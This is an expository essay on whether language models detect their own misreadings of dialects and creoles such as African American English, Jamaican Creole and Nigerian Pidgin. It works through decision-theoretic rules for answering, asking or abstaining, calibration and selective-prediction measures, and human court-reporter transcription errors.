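# Whether language models notice when they misunderstand dialects and creoles

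## Dialects, creoles and unnoticed misunderstanding

In African American English, "She BIN married", with stress on BIN, means that the woman married a long time ago and is still married. People who know only standard English, the form used in schools and print, tend to think it means the marriage is over. In a mailing-list post, *AAVE stressed BEEN interpretation*, Kuha (2000) recalled asking students about the sentence, and most answered that she is not married now. Beyer, Edwards and Fuller (2015), in *Misinterpretation of African American English BIN by adult speakers*, found that speakers of standard American English could hear the difference between *BIN* and *been* but still missed the meaning.

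Language models learn mostly from text in standard varieties, so they can misread dialects and creoles. A model that misreads a sentence can give a fluent answer to something the user never said. Few researchers have directly tested whether models can detect such a misreading and, if they can, whether they then ask the user what was meant, look for a translation or decline to answer. The existing evidence comes from dialects such as African American English, creoles such as Jamaican Creole, and other languages with little text to train on. Results for one of these groups may not hold for another.

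### Dialect continua and creoles

A dialect continuum is a chain of related varieties in which neighbouring varieties are mutually intelligible but distant ones may not be. In Arabic, for example, *DialUp!* (Bafna, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study of machine translation for closely related varieties, places Saudi Arabic near Standard Arabic, with high mutual intelligibility, and Moroccan Arabic far from it. Sounds, endings and vocabulary shift gradually and fairly regularly along such a chain, and the names for points on it are partly a convenience. This is a problem for software that has to choose one name per text. *AfroScope* (2026), a study of automatic language identification in Africa, gives Tunisian, Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic as a typical group of labels that programs confuse, because related varieties share so much vocabulary and spelling.

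A creole is a full language that arose from contact between languages, usually taking most of its vocabulary from one of them, which linguists call the lexifier. Jamaican Creole's lexifier is English, and Haitian Creole's is French. The shared vocabulary can make a creole look closer to its lexifier than it is. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) point out in *KréyoLID* that the two differ in how words change form and combine into sentences. Creoles also form dialect continua. Dent and colleagues put the number of French-based creoles at 10 to 20, depending on how one divides the continua. One continuum of mutually intelligible varieties runs through Guadeloupe, Dominica, Martinique and St Lucia.

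In some places, such as Jamaica, Guyana and Hawaii, there are also many intermediate forms between the deepest creole, the basilect, and the local standard English, the acrolect. Linguists call the whole range a creole continuum. Rickford and King's *Language and Linguistics on Trial* (2016), a study of how courts hear vernacular speakers, cites the Jamaican form *jaan buk* for "John's book", with the owner placed before the thing owned. Speakers use the possessive *-s* only at the standard end of the range, not in the basilect or the middle. One person may move along this range within a conversation, so a model that understands one message from a Jamaican user can fail on the next.

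Nigerian Pidgin is a creole for many of its speakers on the usual definitions, although Nigerians still call it a pidgin. Those definitions class a contact language as a pidgin if it has no native speakers and as a creole if it does, but *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Shode and colleagues, 2024) notes that scholars do not agree on either term. The *Survey chapter* on the language in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures (APiCS) describes it as a first language, or one of the first, for tens of millions of people, while others learn it later and use it only for trading in the market. Having native speakers may not be the right test, because some pidgins, such as Tok Pisin in New Guinea, were already complex before many children grew up speaking them.

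The label "Nigerian Pidgin" also covers two rather different written varieties. The BBC publishes news in West African Pidgin English, while Wikipedia has a Nigerian Pidgin edition in what its contributors call Naija, which is nearer to everyday speech. "Two persons in the car were injured" becomes "Two pesin in di car dey injured" in the BBC style and "Na wund di two pesin get for di moto" in the Wikipedia style. Adelani and colleagues took the same set of Wikipedia sentences in both styles and measured how much vocabulary each version shared with the English translations, dividing the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts together. The overlap with English was 0.80 for the BBC style and 0.52 for Naija. A test score for "Nigerian Pidgin" is hard to interpret without knowing which variety the testers used.

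### Familiar words with other meanings

Similarity to a standard variety generally helps a reader, but it also makes misunderstandings harder to notice. An English speaker who reads the Nigerian Pidgin sentence "À sàbi go" ("I know how to go") will see that *sabi* is unfamiliar and can ask about it or look it up. "À layk go" is easier to misread because it can mean either "I like to go" or "I'm about to go". In "À don go", *don* marks a completed action, so the sentence means "I have gone", but a reader who mistakes *don* for *don't* will understand something close to the opposite. Tone distinguishes *sista* meaning "sister" from *sista* meaning "nurse", but ordinary written Pidgin doesn't mark tone.

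Rickford and King retell an alarming example from a police interview in the United Kingdom. A speaker of Jamaican Creole said that on hearing shots, "mi drap a groun an den mi staat ron" ("I fell to the ground and then I started to run"). The transcript had "I drop the gun, and then I run". The transcriber took *drap* for the English verb "drop", which needs an object, and the creole preposition *a* ("to") for an English article. *Groun* sounds close enough to the Jamaican word for "gun" to be mistaken for it. Each step was plausible, and the result was a sensible English sentence. An interpreter caught the error only by checking the text against the recording.

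Dialects can mislead in the same way. In the Aboriginal English of north-east Arnhem Land in Australia, *half* can mean a small part, and a witness there who spoke of a "half moon" meant a crescent. The opposing lawyer, certain that there had been no half-moon that night, tried to discredit the testimony. In African American English, "he be workin'" means that he works usually or often, and Language Jones' *African American English and Cross Dialect Comprehension* (2018) adds that it can even imply he is not at work now. APiCS's *Survey chapter* on African American English lists *be*, *BIN* and *dən* as markers that closely resemble the English *be*, *been* and *done* but are separate words. They can even appear next to the words they resemble, as in "Sue BIN been to Thornwell", which means that Sue went there a long time ago. Linguists call such forms camouflaged, and according to Weldon,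 who studied their use among middle-class speakers, even the people who use them tend not to notice that they are distinctive.

Many of these examples depend on small grammatical words, which Bafna and colleagues observe diverge quickly between dialects, often in ways that are hard to recognize. They tried replacing dialect words with their equivalents in a larger related language before machine translation into English. For the varieties related to Hindi that the translation model M2M handled poorly, replacing only the grammatical words raised the average score by 12.0 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, while replacing only the other words raised it by 0.3. For French-related creoles, the gains were 3.7 and 2.5 points, and with a second model, Aya-23, both replacements made the creole translations worse. Grammatical words therefore seem to be a major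 obstacle in some dialects, but the evidence for creoles is much weaker.

The closest test of whether models are misled by words that merely look the same involves two separate languages rather than dialects. *When Similar Means Different* (2026) examined Arabic and Hebrew words that share a root or a sound, including false friends, which look related but mean different things. For each false friend, only the Arabic sentence or only the Hebrew one was right. When Gemma-4-31B-IT got these wrong in ordinary spelling without vowel marks, it mostly accepted both sentences, an error that would also be a concern with dialects. But in a related task, Qwen3.6-Plus erred in both directions and often mistook truly related words for false friends, so trusting resemblance cannot explain all the errors.

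Partial understanding also gives people a reason not to seek help. Official guidance in England lists Jamaican Patois among the languages for which courts provide interpreters. But an interpreter told Rickford and King that many people, including police, resist using the full service, often saying "we can understand most of what is being said".

Errors are easier to notice when the output is nonsense. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes an automatic translation feature that mistook Louisiana Creole for Bambara, a West African language, and produced "I'm sure I did example to show coffee li marsh pa". Readers are unlikely to act on that, but a fluent error such as "I drop the gun" could go into a case file unnoticed.

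### Misunderstanding, ambiguity and ignorance

A model that has not understood the words needs a different remedy from one that has understood an ambiguous request, or one that has understood a question but does not know the answer. In African American English, "Sue BIN singing" can mean either that Sue started singing a long time ago and is still singing, or that she took up singing long ago and still sings from time to time. A listener who knows the dialect can ask which is meant, but someone who hears "Sue has been singing" does not have those two readings in mind and will probably ask about the wrong thing. If the question is what year Sue started, even a fluent listener may not know, and rewording the question will not help, so the listener would need to ask someone who might know, such as Sue's sister.

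A reply of "I don't know" can sound honest and still mislead. If the model has not understood the question, the user may conclude that the answer is unavailable, even though the same question in standard English would have produced it.

*NaijaFacts* (2026) tries to separate language problems from gaps in knowledge. The study asked several models questions about Nigeria in Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa, and had them answer either in the language of the question or in English. The answer language changed accuracy by no more than two points for any model. The paper attributes the errors to missing facts, and trouble expressing an answer does seem an unlikely cause. Misreading the question is harder to rule out from this comparison alone, because the question stayed in the same language both times.

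A second comparison tested the models on facts about Britain and the United States, in English and in the Nigerian languages. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored about the same in both, with changes between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 3. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points, about two thirds of their English scores. Because they had answered the lost questions correctly in English, the losses came from the language rather than from missing knowledge. The figures average Pidgin, a creole, with three languages unrelated to English, so they do not show how well the models handle Pidgin alone.

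### Holding back

A comprehension failure occurs when a model assigns the input a meaning the speaker did not intend, or no usable meaning. If the model then answers or acts with no sign of doubt, the failure is an unnoticed misunderstanding. Deferral is any response that instead holds back from acting on a doubtful reading.

The simplest form of deferral is abstention, or declining to answer. This prevents a wrong action, but a system that declined every message in dialect would be useless to the people who write that way. A clarification request asks the speaker what they meant. In the half moon case, an interpreter settled the matter by asking the witness to draw what he had seen. But answering questions takes the speaker some effort, and the linguist Walt Wolfram, quoted by Rickford and King, remarks that the responsibility for avoiding misunderstanding already falls disproportionately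 on the group with less power.

A system can also call a translator, human or automatic, but it must first detect that the text is not in the standard variety. According to work that Dent and colleagues cite, Nigerian Pidgin is among the hardest languages to detect in large collections of text because it overlaps so much with English. If software classifies a Pidgin message as English, nothing will prompt it to call a translator. Finally, the system can pass the case to a person. That helps only if the person knows the variety, because people also misunderstand, as did the transcriber who wrote "gun" and the lawyer who disputed the moon.

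### Acting on a misreading

When a chatbot only talks, users can often spot a misreading in its reply and correct it. They have less chance to do so when the system acts on their behalf. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, name customer service, content moderation and education as settings where misinterpretation can restrict access to services or penalise users unfairly.

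When an assistant books or buys something, a misunderstanding can lead to actions that may be hard to reverse. Suppose a user tells an assistant "Sue be at the grocery store" and asks it to send her a parcel. The sentence means that Sue is often there. An assistant that reads it as her present location will send a courier to a shop where she may not be. Or suppose a Nigerian user asks in Pidgin for *moto* for Saturday. The word means a vehicle, typically a car, and Pidgin does not require speakers to mark the plural. If the assistant hires a motorcycle, it has misunderstood the word. It might also understand the word correctly but hire one car for a party that needed three. In that case the request was ambiguous, and a short question would have resolved it.

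People who rely on a translation or an edited text may never see the original. An assistant correcting the grammar of a letter could change "She BIN married" to "She was married", which is standard English but wrongly implies that she is no longer married. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Deas and colleagues in which models rewrote African American English as mainstream English and routinely failed to preserve its meaning and tone.

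## When a system should answer, ask or decline

A model that is unsure what "She BIN married" means can answer anyway, ask the speaker or decline. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how serious a mistake would be. Decision theory gives a fairly simple rule for choosing, but the rule relies on the model's confidence, which is too high when the model misunderstands without noticing.

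### The answering rule

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and declining earns nothing. If the answer has probability p of being correct, answering is worth on average

p − (1 − p)λ

which is above zero when p > λ/(1 + λ). If a mistake costs as much as a correct answer earns (λ = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. At λ = 4 it needs a probability above 0.8, and at λ = 99 above 0.99. So the same reading of "Sue be at the grocery store" might be good enough for small talk but not for sending a courier.

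Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule to test scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a test deducts t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above t. They argue that most benchmarks instead give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". In that case λ and the threshold are both 0, and a model gets its highest expected score by always guessing.

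Declining can also harm users, such as someone who needs to report a crime in Jamaican Creole and is turned away. If the penalty for declining is a points, the threshold for answering falls to (λ − a)/(1 + λ), so with λ = 4 and a = 1 the system should answer above 0.6 rather than 0.8. The examples below set this penalty to zero, which makes refusals look better than they are for the people who receive them.

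Language models do not reliably follow the rule on their own. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models in the prompt how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, up to 100, and let them decline exam questions. The models declined about as rarely under high penalties as under low ones. The researchers then applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score under penalties of 10 or more from −0.54 to −0.09, after adjusting for the size of the penalty.

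*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B's confidence predicted when it would decline, and that it declined more often when its instructions set a higher threshold. It still gave its own confidence too little weight. Without an instructed threshold, it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 38.6%, which would be the right cutoff if a mistake were penalized by only about 0.63 points. For now, having ordinary software apply the threshold seems safer than leaving it to the model.

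### The asking rule

Now suppose that the system can ask a question. The question costs c points, mostly in the user's time, and after the reply the system answers correctly with probability q. Asking is then worth

q − (1 − q)λ − c.

Asking is worth more than answering immediately if q − p > c/(1 + λ), and worth more than declining if q > (λ + c)/(1 + λ). The system should ask when both conditions hold.

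With λ = 4, c = 0.4 and q = 0.95, asking is worth 0.35 points. It beats answering whenever p is below 0.87 and always beats declining, so the system should never decline. If replies raise accuracy only to 0.85, asking is worth −0.15 and the system should never ask. The choice between asking and declining therefore depends on how much the reply will help, and a very doubtful first reading is not by itself a reason to decline.

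Higher stakes make the burden of asking a question less important, but they also raise the accuracy that the system needs after the reply. At λ = 99 and c = 0.4, asking is worthwhile only if q is above 0.994. One question often won't make the system that accurate, so it may be better to pass the case to someone who speaks the variety.

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an assistant that took this approach. LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was middling and opened the calendar when it was high. A low probability meant that the user probably did not want to schedule anything, whereas someone who has typed a request in Nigerian Pidgin certainly wants something, even if the system gives every interpretation a low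 probability.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a study of AI agents with corrupted memories, proves a rule of the same form, under which an agent should ask when its probability of error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the reply. The paper adds that the theorem is not evidence about "how accurate real clarification is". That accuracy is a particular concern for dialects and creoles, because the reply will probably be in the same variety as the original message. If the model misreads the reply too, asking may hardly improve its chance of being right.

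If a reply leaves the matter unclear, the system can still decline. Suppose that 70% of replies bring accuracy to 0.98 and the other 30% leave it at 0.5. Average accuracy is then 0.836, so with λ = 4 and c = 0.4, asking and then always answering is worth −0.22. But if the system declines after the unclear replies, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.23. This type of calculation, which compares the best decision after each possible reply with the best decision now, gives the value of information.

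*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which language models estimate how valuable the answer to a question would be before deciding whether to ask it. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One of those alternatives kept asking questions until the model's stated confidence passed a fixed threshold, and the best threshold changed with the task and the penalty for each question.

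Sometimes it is better to act first and let the user correct the result. Suppose p is 0.7, the user catches 90% of mistakes in time, and a correction loses 0.2 points and always works. Acting immediately is then worth about 0.80, compared with 0.35 for asking. If nobody can catch the mistake before the courier leaves, acting is worth −0.5. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows for such corrections. The system often calculated that a question would add nothing when corrections were easy to make. In a household planning task that didn't allow corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. A language model played the users, so the results don't show how real people would respond,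 let alone speakers of a dialect or creole.

Both methods have a serious weakness when the model does not know the variety. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, a language model proposes the possible intentions and estimates how well each fits the conversation. Dong and colleagues also get their probabilities from a language model. If the model has never learned the meaning of stressed *BIN*, it may consider only interpretations in which the marriage has ended. A question about whether the woman is still married will then appear to have no value, even though the system should ask it.

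### Calibration, ranking and coverage

The rules above assume that p is known, but a real system has only a confidence score, s. Researchers judge such scores with several measures, which can give conflicting results.

Calibration concerns whether stated confidence matches accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

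ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |aₖ − sₖ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the share of those that are correct and sₖ their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

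AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of the correct answer and s⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every error, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, point out that this measure ignores how many errors there are, so a model that is usually wrong can still score well.

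The risk-coverage curve shows what happens when a system answers only above a threshold τ, which is called selective prediction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines its two axes, which for N test inputs come to

coverage(τ) = (inputs with s ≥ τ) / N

risk(τ) = (wrong answers with s ≥ τ) / (inputs with s ≥ τ)

Raising the threshold τ lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, lowers risk as well. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes this tradeoff across all thresholds in one number. Traub and colleagues argue that this area gives too much weight to errors made at high confidence, and they prefer to divide the number of wrong answers by all N inputs, not just the answered ones. Their version is useful here because, if every wrong answer comes from a misreading, it is the share of all messages that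 end in an unnoticed misunderstanding.

A badly calibrated system can still give every wrong answer a lower confidence than every correct one. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 answers right, with a confidence of 0.99 for each correct answer and 0.98 for each wrong one. Its ECE is about 0.39, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.985 would remove every error. A second model might get 70 of 100 right and give every answer a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so any threshold would make it answer everything or nothing.

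This limits the benefit of recalibration, a common repair that rescales scores to match accuracy on test data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that if rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, the system will accept the same inputs at any given coverage and make the same errors on them. Rescaling can still move a group of answers to the correct side of a fixed threshold, but it cannot separate correct from incorrect answers that share a score. In the paper's tests on images, a standard form of rescaling greatly improved calibration but hardly changed the ranking, while averaging five separately trained networks improved both.

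They also found that scores became less useful as test images differed more from the training images. Dialect text could well cause the same problem for a model trained mainly on a standard variety, but these image tests did not measure calibration on dialects.

### One threshold for two groups

In an invented example, the penalty for a mistake is λ = 4, so the threshold is 0.8, and the system receives 1,000 messages in the standard variety and 1,000 in a dialect.

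In the standard variety, the system assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 900 messages and answers 90% of them correctly. It declines the other 100 because their confidence is below the threshold. In the dialect, it assigns 0.9 to 600 messages, again answering 90% correctly, and 100 fall below the threshold. It misreads the other 300, assigning them a confidence of 0.85 but answering only 20% correctly.

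| | Standard, threshold 0.8 | Dialect, threshold 0.8 | Dialect, threshold 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 900 | 900 | 600 |
| Correct | 810 | 600 | 540 |
| Wrong | 90 | 300 | 60 |
| Accuracy on answered messages | 90% | 66.7% | 90% |
| Net value | +450 | −600 | +300 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the system answers 90% of each group's messages, but the dialect speakers would be better off if it answered none of theirs. Checking only how often the system declines would not reveal this difference. Raising the threshold to 0.88 stops the system from answering the messages it misread, which brings the dialect group's value to +300 without any loss to the standard group. The dialect speakers then get 600 answers to the standard group's 900, but the answers are equally accurate.

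The usual measures give opposite results for the two groups. Among the answered messages, ECE is 0 for the standard group and 0.22 for the dialect, so the system is better calibrated on the standard group. But AUROC, which measures only ranking, is 0.5 for the standard group, where every answer has the same score, and 0.85 for the dialect, which makes the system look much better on the dialect even though it misreads it.

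The higher threshold works only because the misread messages score slightly lower than the rest. If they also scored 0.9, no threshold could separate them from the others, and the best the system could do for the dialect group would be to decline every message. Recalibrating on dialect data would lower all 900 scores to 0.667, which is accurate on average, but the system would still decline every message.

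An operator who looks only at overall results may not notice the problem with dialect messages. Suppose the misread messages score 0.9 and dialect makes up a tenth of the traffic. The average value would be +345 per 1,000 messages, ECE would be about 0.02, and a threshold that declined every message would look like a very poor choice.

Asking could do better than declining. With the earlier numbers (c = 0.4 and q = 0.95), the system should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.87, so it would ask about misread messages that score 0.85. Each would be worth +0.35 instead of −3. With the 100 low-scoring messages in each group included, the totals would be +485 for the standard group and +440 for the dialect. But if the system often misreads the replies too and gets only 60% right after asking, each of the 300 exchanges is worth −1.4, which is better than a confident wrong reading but worse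 than declining.

### When selective prediction widens gaps

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that real classifiers can treat groups just as unequally. They used five datasets on which models were known to take shortcuts:

- CelebA: identifying hair colour in photographs, with gender as the shortcut.
- CivilComments: identifying toxic online comments, with mentions of Christianity as the shortcut.
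- Waterbirds: telling waterbirds from land birds, with the background as the shortcut.
- CheXpert-device: finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the presence of a support device as the shortcut.
- MultiNLI: judging whether one sentence follows from another, with negation words as the shortcut.

Each combination of correct label and shortcut formed a group. In the X-ray data, one group had fluid around the lungs but no support device. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model that relies on tubes to detect it will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A model that reads Pidgin *don* as English *don't* relies on a familiar cue in much the same way. This is only an analogy, since none of the datasets groups people by dialect or creole.

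On all five datasets, average accuracy improved when the models declined more often, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often improved less or got worse. On CelebA, that group's accuracy fell as the model declined more often, because the model's most confident answers for the group were more likely to be wrong. Results were mixed on Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments. On MultiNLI, the worst group improved from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of all inputs, but the next-worst group improved from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

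Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but distributed them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones for the worst-performing group.

Their main theorem explains when a higher threshold will backfire. It uses the margin of an answer, which is the confidence if the answer is correct and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Confident errors therefore lie far to the left of zero, and raising the threshold removes the answers closest to zero first. If F(x) is the share of margins at or below x, accuracy at threshold τ is

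A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

The theorem assumes that the margins are symmetric around their mean and that the logarithm of F is concave at all values up to the mean. The second condition, left-log-concavity, holds for the normal distribution and many other common distributions. Under these conditions, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the system is right at least half the time when it answers everything, and never improves accuracy otherwise.

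If a model usually misreads a dialect, a stricter threshold could give the dialect's speakers fewer answers and make a larger share of those answers wrong. But the theorem does not cover every case. In the invented example, although answers to the misread messages were wrong 80% of the time, those messages scored lower than the well-understood ones, so a stricter threshold helped the dialect group. Real margins are often lopsided too. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, accuracy for the worst groups started above 50%, then rose and later fell as the models declined more often.

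Even when a stricter threshold helps everyone, it will probably help the better-served group more. Jones and colleagues derived a condition that the worst group must meet to do at least as well as it would under the imaginary system that ignores groups. If one group starts at 90% accuracy and the other at 66.7%, the worse group's margins must be more than three times as dense near zero as the better group's, meaning that many more of its answers must be close calls. In simulations with normal distributions, groups rarely met the condition.

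To close the accuracy gap between groups before setting any threshold, they trained models with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which reduces the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The resulting models had much smaller gaps, and accuracy on the worst group improved consistently as coverage fell, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO needs group labels only during training, but for dialects that would still mean collecting a good deal of labelled text. The experiments also used fairly small classifiers from before the era of chatbots.

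### Different thresholds for different groups

Another proposal is to keep the existing model and control how often it declines for each group. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, developed a method for yes-or-no classifiers that lets the operator set the share of each group that receives an answer. It then minimises errors while keeping to those shares and giving each group the same proportion of positive decisions. Beyond the existing classifier, it needs only unlabelled examples from each group.

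Equal shares would not help in the invented example, where both groups already have 90% coverage. An operator would have to lower the dialect group's share to 60%, and would need labelled dialect data to find that figure. Schreuder and Chzhen also allow unequal shares, so that more cases from a disadvantaged group can go to a human reviewer. They warn that this assumes the reviewer is accurate and fair, a standard that the transcriber who turned "groun" into "gun" did not meet.

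There may also be legal reasons to avoid a single threshold. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue that using one to withhold uncertain predictions could amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, and they list group-specific thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives. Language variety is not a protected characteristic under the Act, but race is, and the two are often correlated. The paper tends to favour showing the prediction with a warning. An assistant could similarly state how it has understood a message before acting on it, which would make a misreading easier for the user to correct.

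Schreuder and Chzhen's method has a more basic problem with dialects, because it needs to know which group each input belongs to. Dialect speakers usually haven't told the system which variety they are using, and software often mistakes Nigerian Pidgin for English. Identifying the group is feasible for separate languages, and *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested separate thresholds for 51 language versions of the same items. It found that a single threshold gave unequal coverage, and that translating the inputs reduced the gaps.

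Many speakers do not fit one label. Jamaican users may shift along the creole continuum mid-conversation, so a threshold chosen for "Jamaican Creole" would be too strict for some messages and perhaps too lax for others. Finer labels would leave less data for each group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that fairness checks usually cover only broad groups, although declining to answer when confidence is low can affect small subgroups unequally.

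A system could estimate the probability w that a message is in the dialect instead of choosing a label. In the harder version of the example, every answered message scores 0.9, but accuracy is 90% for the standard variety and 66.7% for the dialect. Expected accuracy is then 0.9 − 0.233w, which falls below the 0.8 threshold once w passes about 0.43. If asking carries a penalty of 0.4 and raises accuracy to 0.95, the system should start asking once w passes about 0.13.

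This calculation replaces the label with an estimate, but it still assumes that messages come from one of two varieties with known accuracies. Along a creole continuum, accuracy may fall gradually with distance from the standard, so the system would need to estimate that distance for each message. The system would also question many people it had understood correctly. In the example, 600 of the 900 dialect messages that score 0.9 need no question, but the scores don't distinguish them from the other 300.

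## Human listeners and recorded cases of unnoticed misunderstanding

Human listeners also misunderstand dialects and creoles, and linguists have documented this since at least the 1970s. The best figures come from an experiment with court reporters, who transcribe testimony word for word. Reports from courts and police forces show what a misunderstanding can lead to, but not how common misunderstandings are, because errors that nobody notices are not recorded.

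### Court reporters in Philadelphia

In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested 27 court reporters, about a third of the official pool in Philadelphia. All held certificates that require 95% accuracy, but the tests for these mostly use the speech of lawyers and judges. The researchers recorded nine native speakers of African American English, from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, reading 83 sentences taken from real speech. Most contained grammar specific to the dialect, such as "He been don't eat meat" and "When you tryna go to the store?"

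Language Jones' *Testifying While Black*, a blog post by two of the researchers, describes the procedure. After a warning tone, the reporters heard a sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. They had to transcribe it and then paraphrase it in "classroom English", though only transcription is part of their job. They told the researchers that the sound was better than in court, and they often spent the last five seconds waiting.

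On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words right and 59.5% of the sentences entirely right. None reached 95% on either measure. If every word had the same independent chance of error, they would have gotten only about 39% of five-word sentences entirely right, so the errors seem to have clustered in sentences that the reporters got badly wrong.

In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed who was involved, what happened, when or where. That is about three quarters of the transcriptions with any error. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* gives the example "That cop partner been got transferred", where the stress on *been* means that the transfer happened a good while ago. One court reporter wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred", which adds a name and omits the timing. That omission could matter a great deal if someone's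 alibi depended on when the transfer happened.

According to the newspaper, 11% of the transcriptions were gibberish. Even if all of those count towards the 31%, at least 20% changed the content without being gibberish. Taylor Jones, one of the researchers, told VICE that some errors did no harm because nobody could interpret them. A lawyer who read "Wallets is the friend big" would know it was an error, but the line about Ben looks like ordinary testimony.

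The reporters did even worse at paraphrasing, getting only 33% of sentences right. The blog post also gives a failure rate of 77% in one place, but 33% is the correct success rate according to the Linguistic Society of America's press release, *Testifying while black* (2019). Some reporters transcribed every word of a sentence correctly but paraphrased it wrongly, and a few paraphrased a sentence correctly despite errors in their transcription. Repeating a speaker's words accurately is therefore poor evidence of understanding them.

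Accuracy did not differ significantly by years on the job, race or education. One white reporter understood stressed *BIN* every time. The Inquirer also reported that Black reporters paraphrased somewhat better than the others, though their transcriptions were no more accurate. The researchers chose sentences that contained dialect grammar, so the error rates would probably be lower over a full day of testimony, in which many sentences have none of these features.

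Neither the study's abstract nor the blog post mentions a measure of whether the reporters knew when they were wrong, such as a confidence rating. The researchers' remarks about awareness come from conversations after the test. Many reporters wished the speakers used "better" English, and according to Language Jones, they blamed the speakers for the nonsense in their own transcripts. Some reporters gave no paraphrase for a sentence, which may mean they knew they had not understood it. But the one who heard "He don't eat meat" as "He's bindling me" gave the same words as the paraphrase, and it is hard to tell whether that reporter had doubts.

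The press release refers to earlier research in which speakers of mainstream American English were unaware of their own misunderstandings. Language Jones had made the same point more cautiously in 2018, drawing on personal experience and "some limited research". The experiment shows that trained listeners often get this dialect wrong in good conditions, but not how often they fail to notice.

### Questions about stressed BIN

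The linguist John Rickford published an early paper on *BIN* in 1975. According to Language Jones, it mentions an informal survey in which white participants gave several different meanings for "they been got married", all wrong. Kuha quotes another of Rickford's questions, in which someone asks "Is she married?" and someone else answers "She BIN married". The respondent ticks "yes" or "no" to say whether she is married now. Neither Kuha nor Language Jones gives figures for Rickford's own respondents, so their accounts show that people make the error but not how often.

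Kuha tried some of Rickford's questions on a grammar class after explaining stressed *BIN* in some detail. The students generally interpreted it well, but 14 of the 40 still answered that the woman is not married now. All but three were white students from Indiana. This was a homework exercise rather than a controlled experiment, but it suggests that people can still use the standard English reading after the dialect one has been explained to them.

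Teachers have made similar mistakes with children. In work that William Labov published in 1972, white teachers in Harlem considered how a child might answer a question about homework. Most thought "I been did my homework" meant that the child had not finished it, but it means that the child finished it long ago. A teacher who trusted that reading could punish a child who had already done the work.

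A yes-or-no question reveals a wrong interpretation but not how sure the respondent was, because someone who guesses can give the same answer as someone who feels certain. Clearer audio alone is unlikely to prevent the error, since the speakers of standard American English whom Beyer and colleagues tested could already hear and produce the difference between *BIN* and *been*.

None of this shows how a language model behaves. The listeners in these studies heard the stress on *BIN*, which ordinary spelling does not mark. A model may also have read far more African American English than a typical court reporter has heard. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, compared human and AI transcription and found that both made more mistakes on Black English than on standard American English. The mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in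 ways that mattered legally. But both could make these mistakes without both tending to overlook them.

### Dialect in the legal record

Court reporters do not always speak up when they have doubts, so their silence does not prove that they noticed no problem. Under Philadelphia's rules, they are supposed to ask when they are unsure of what they heard, but many told the researchers that they felt discouraged from asking. An anonymous court reporter told Rickford and King of often wanting to stand up in court and scream for an interpreter.

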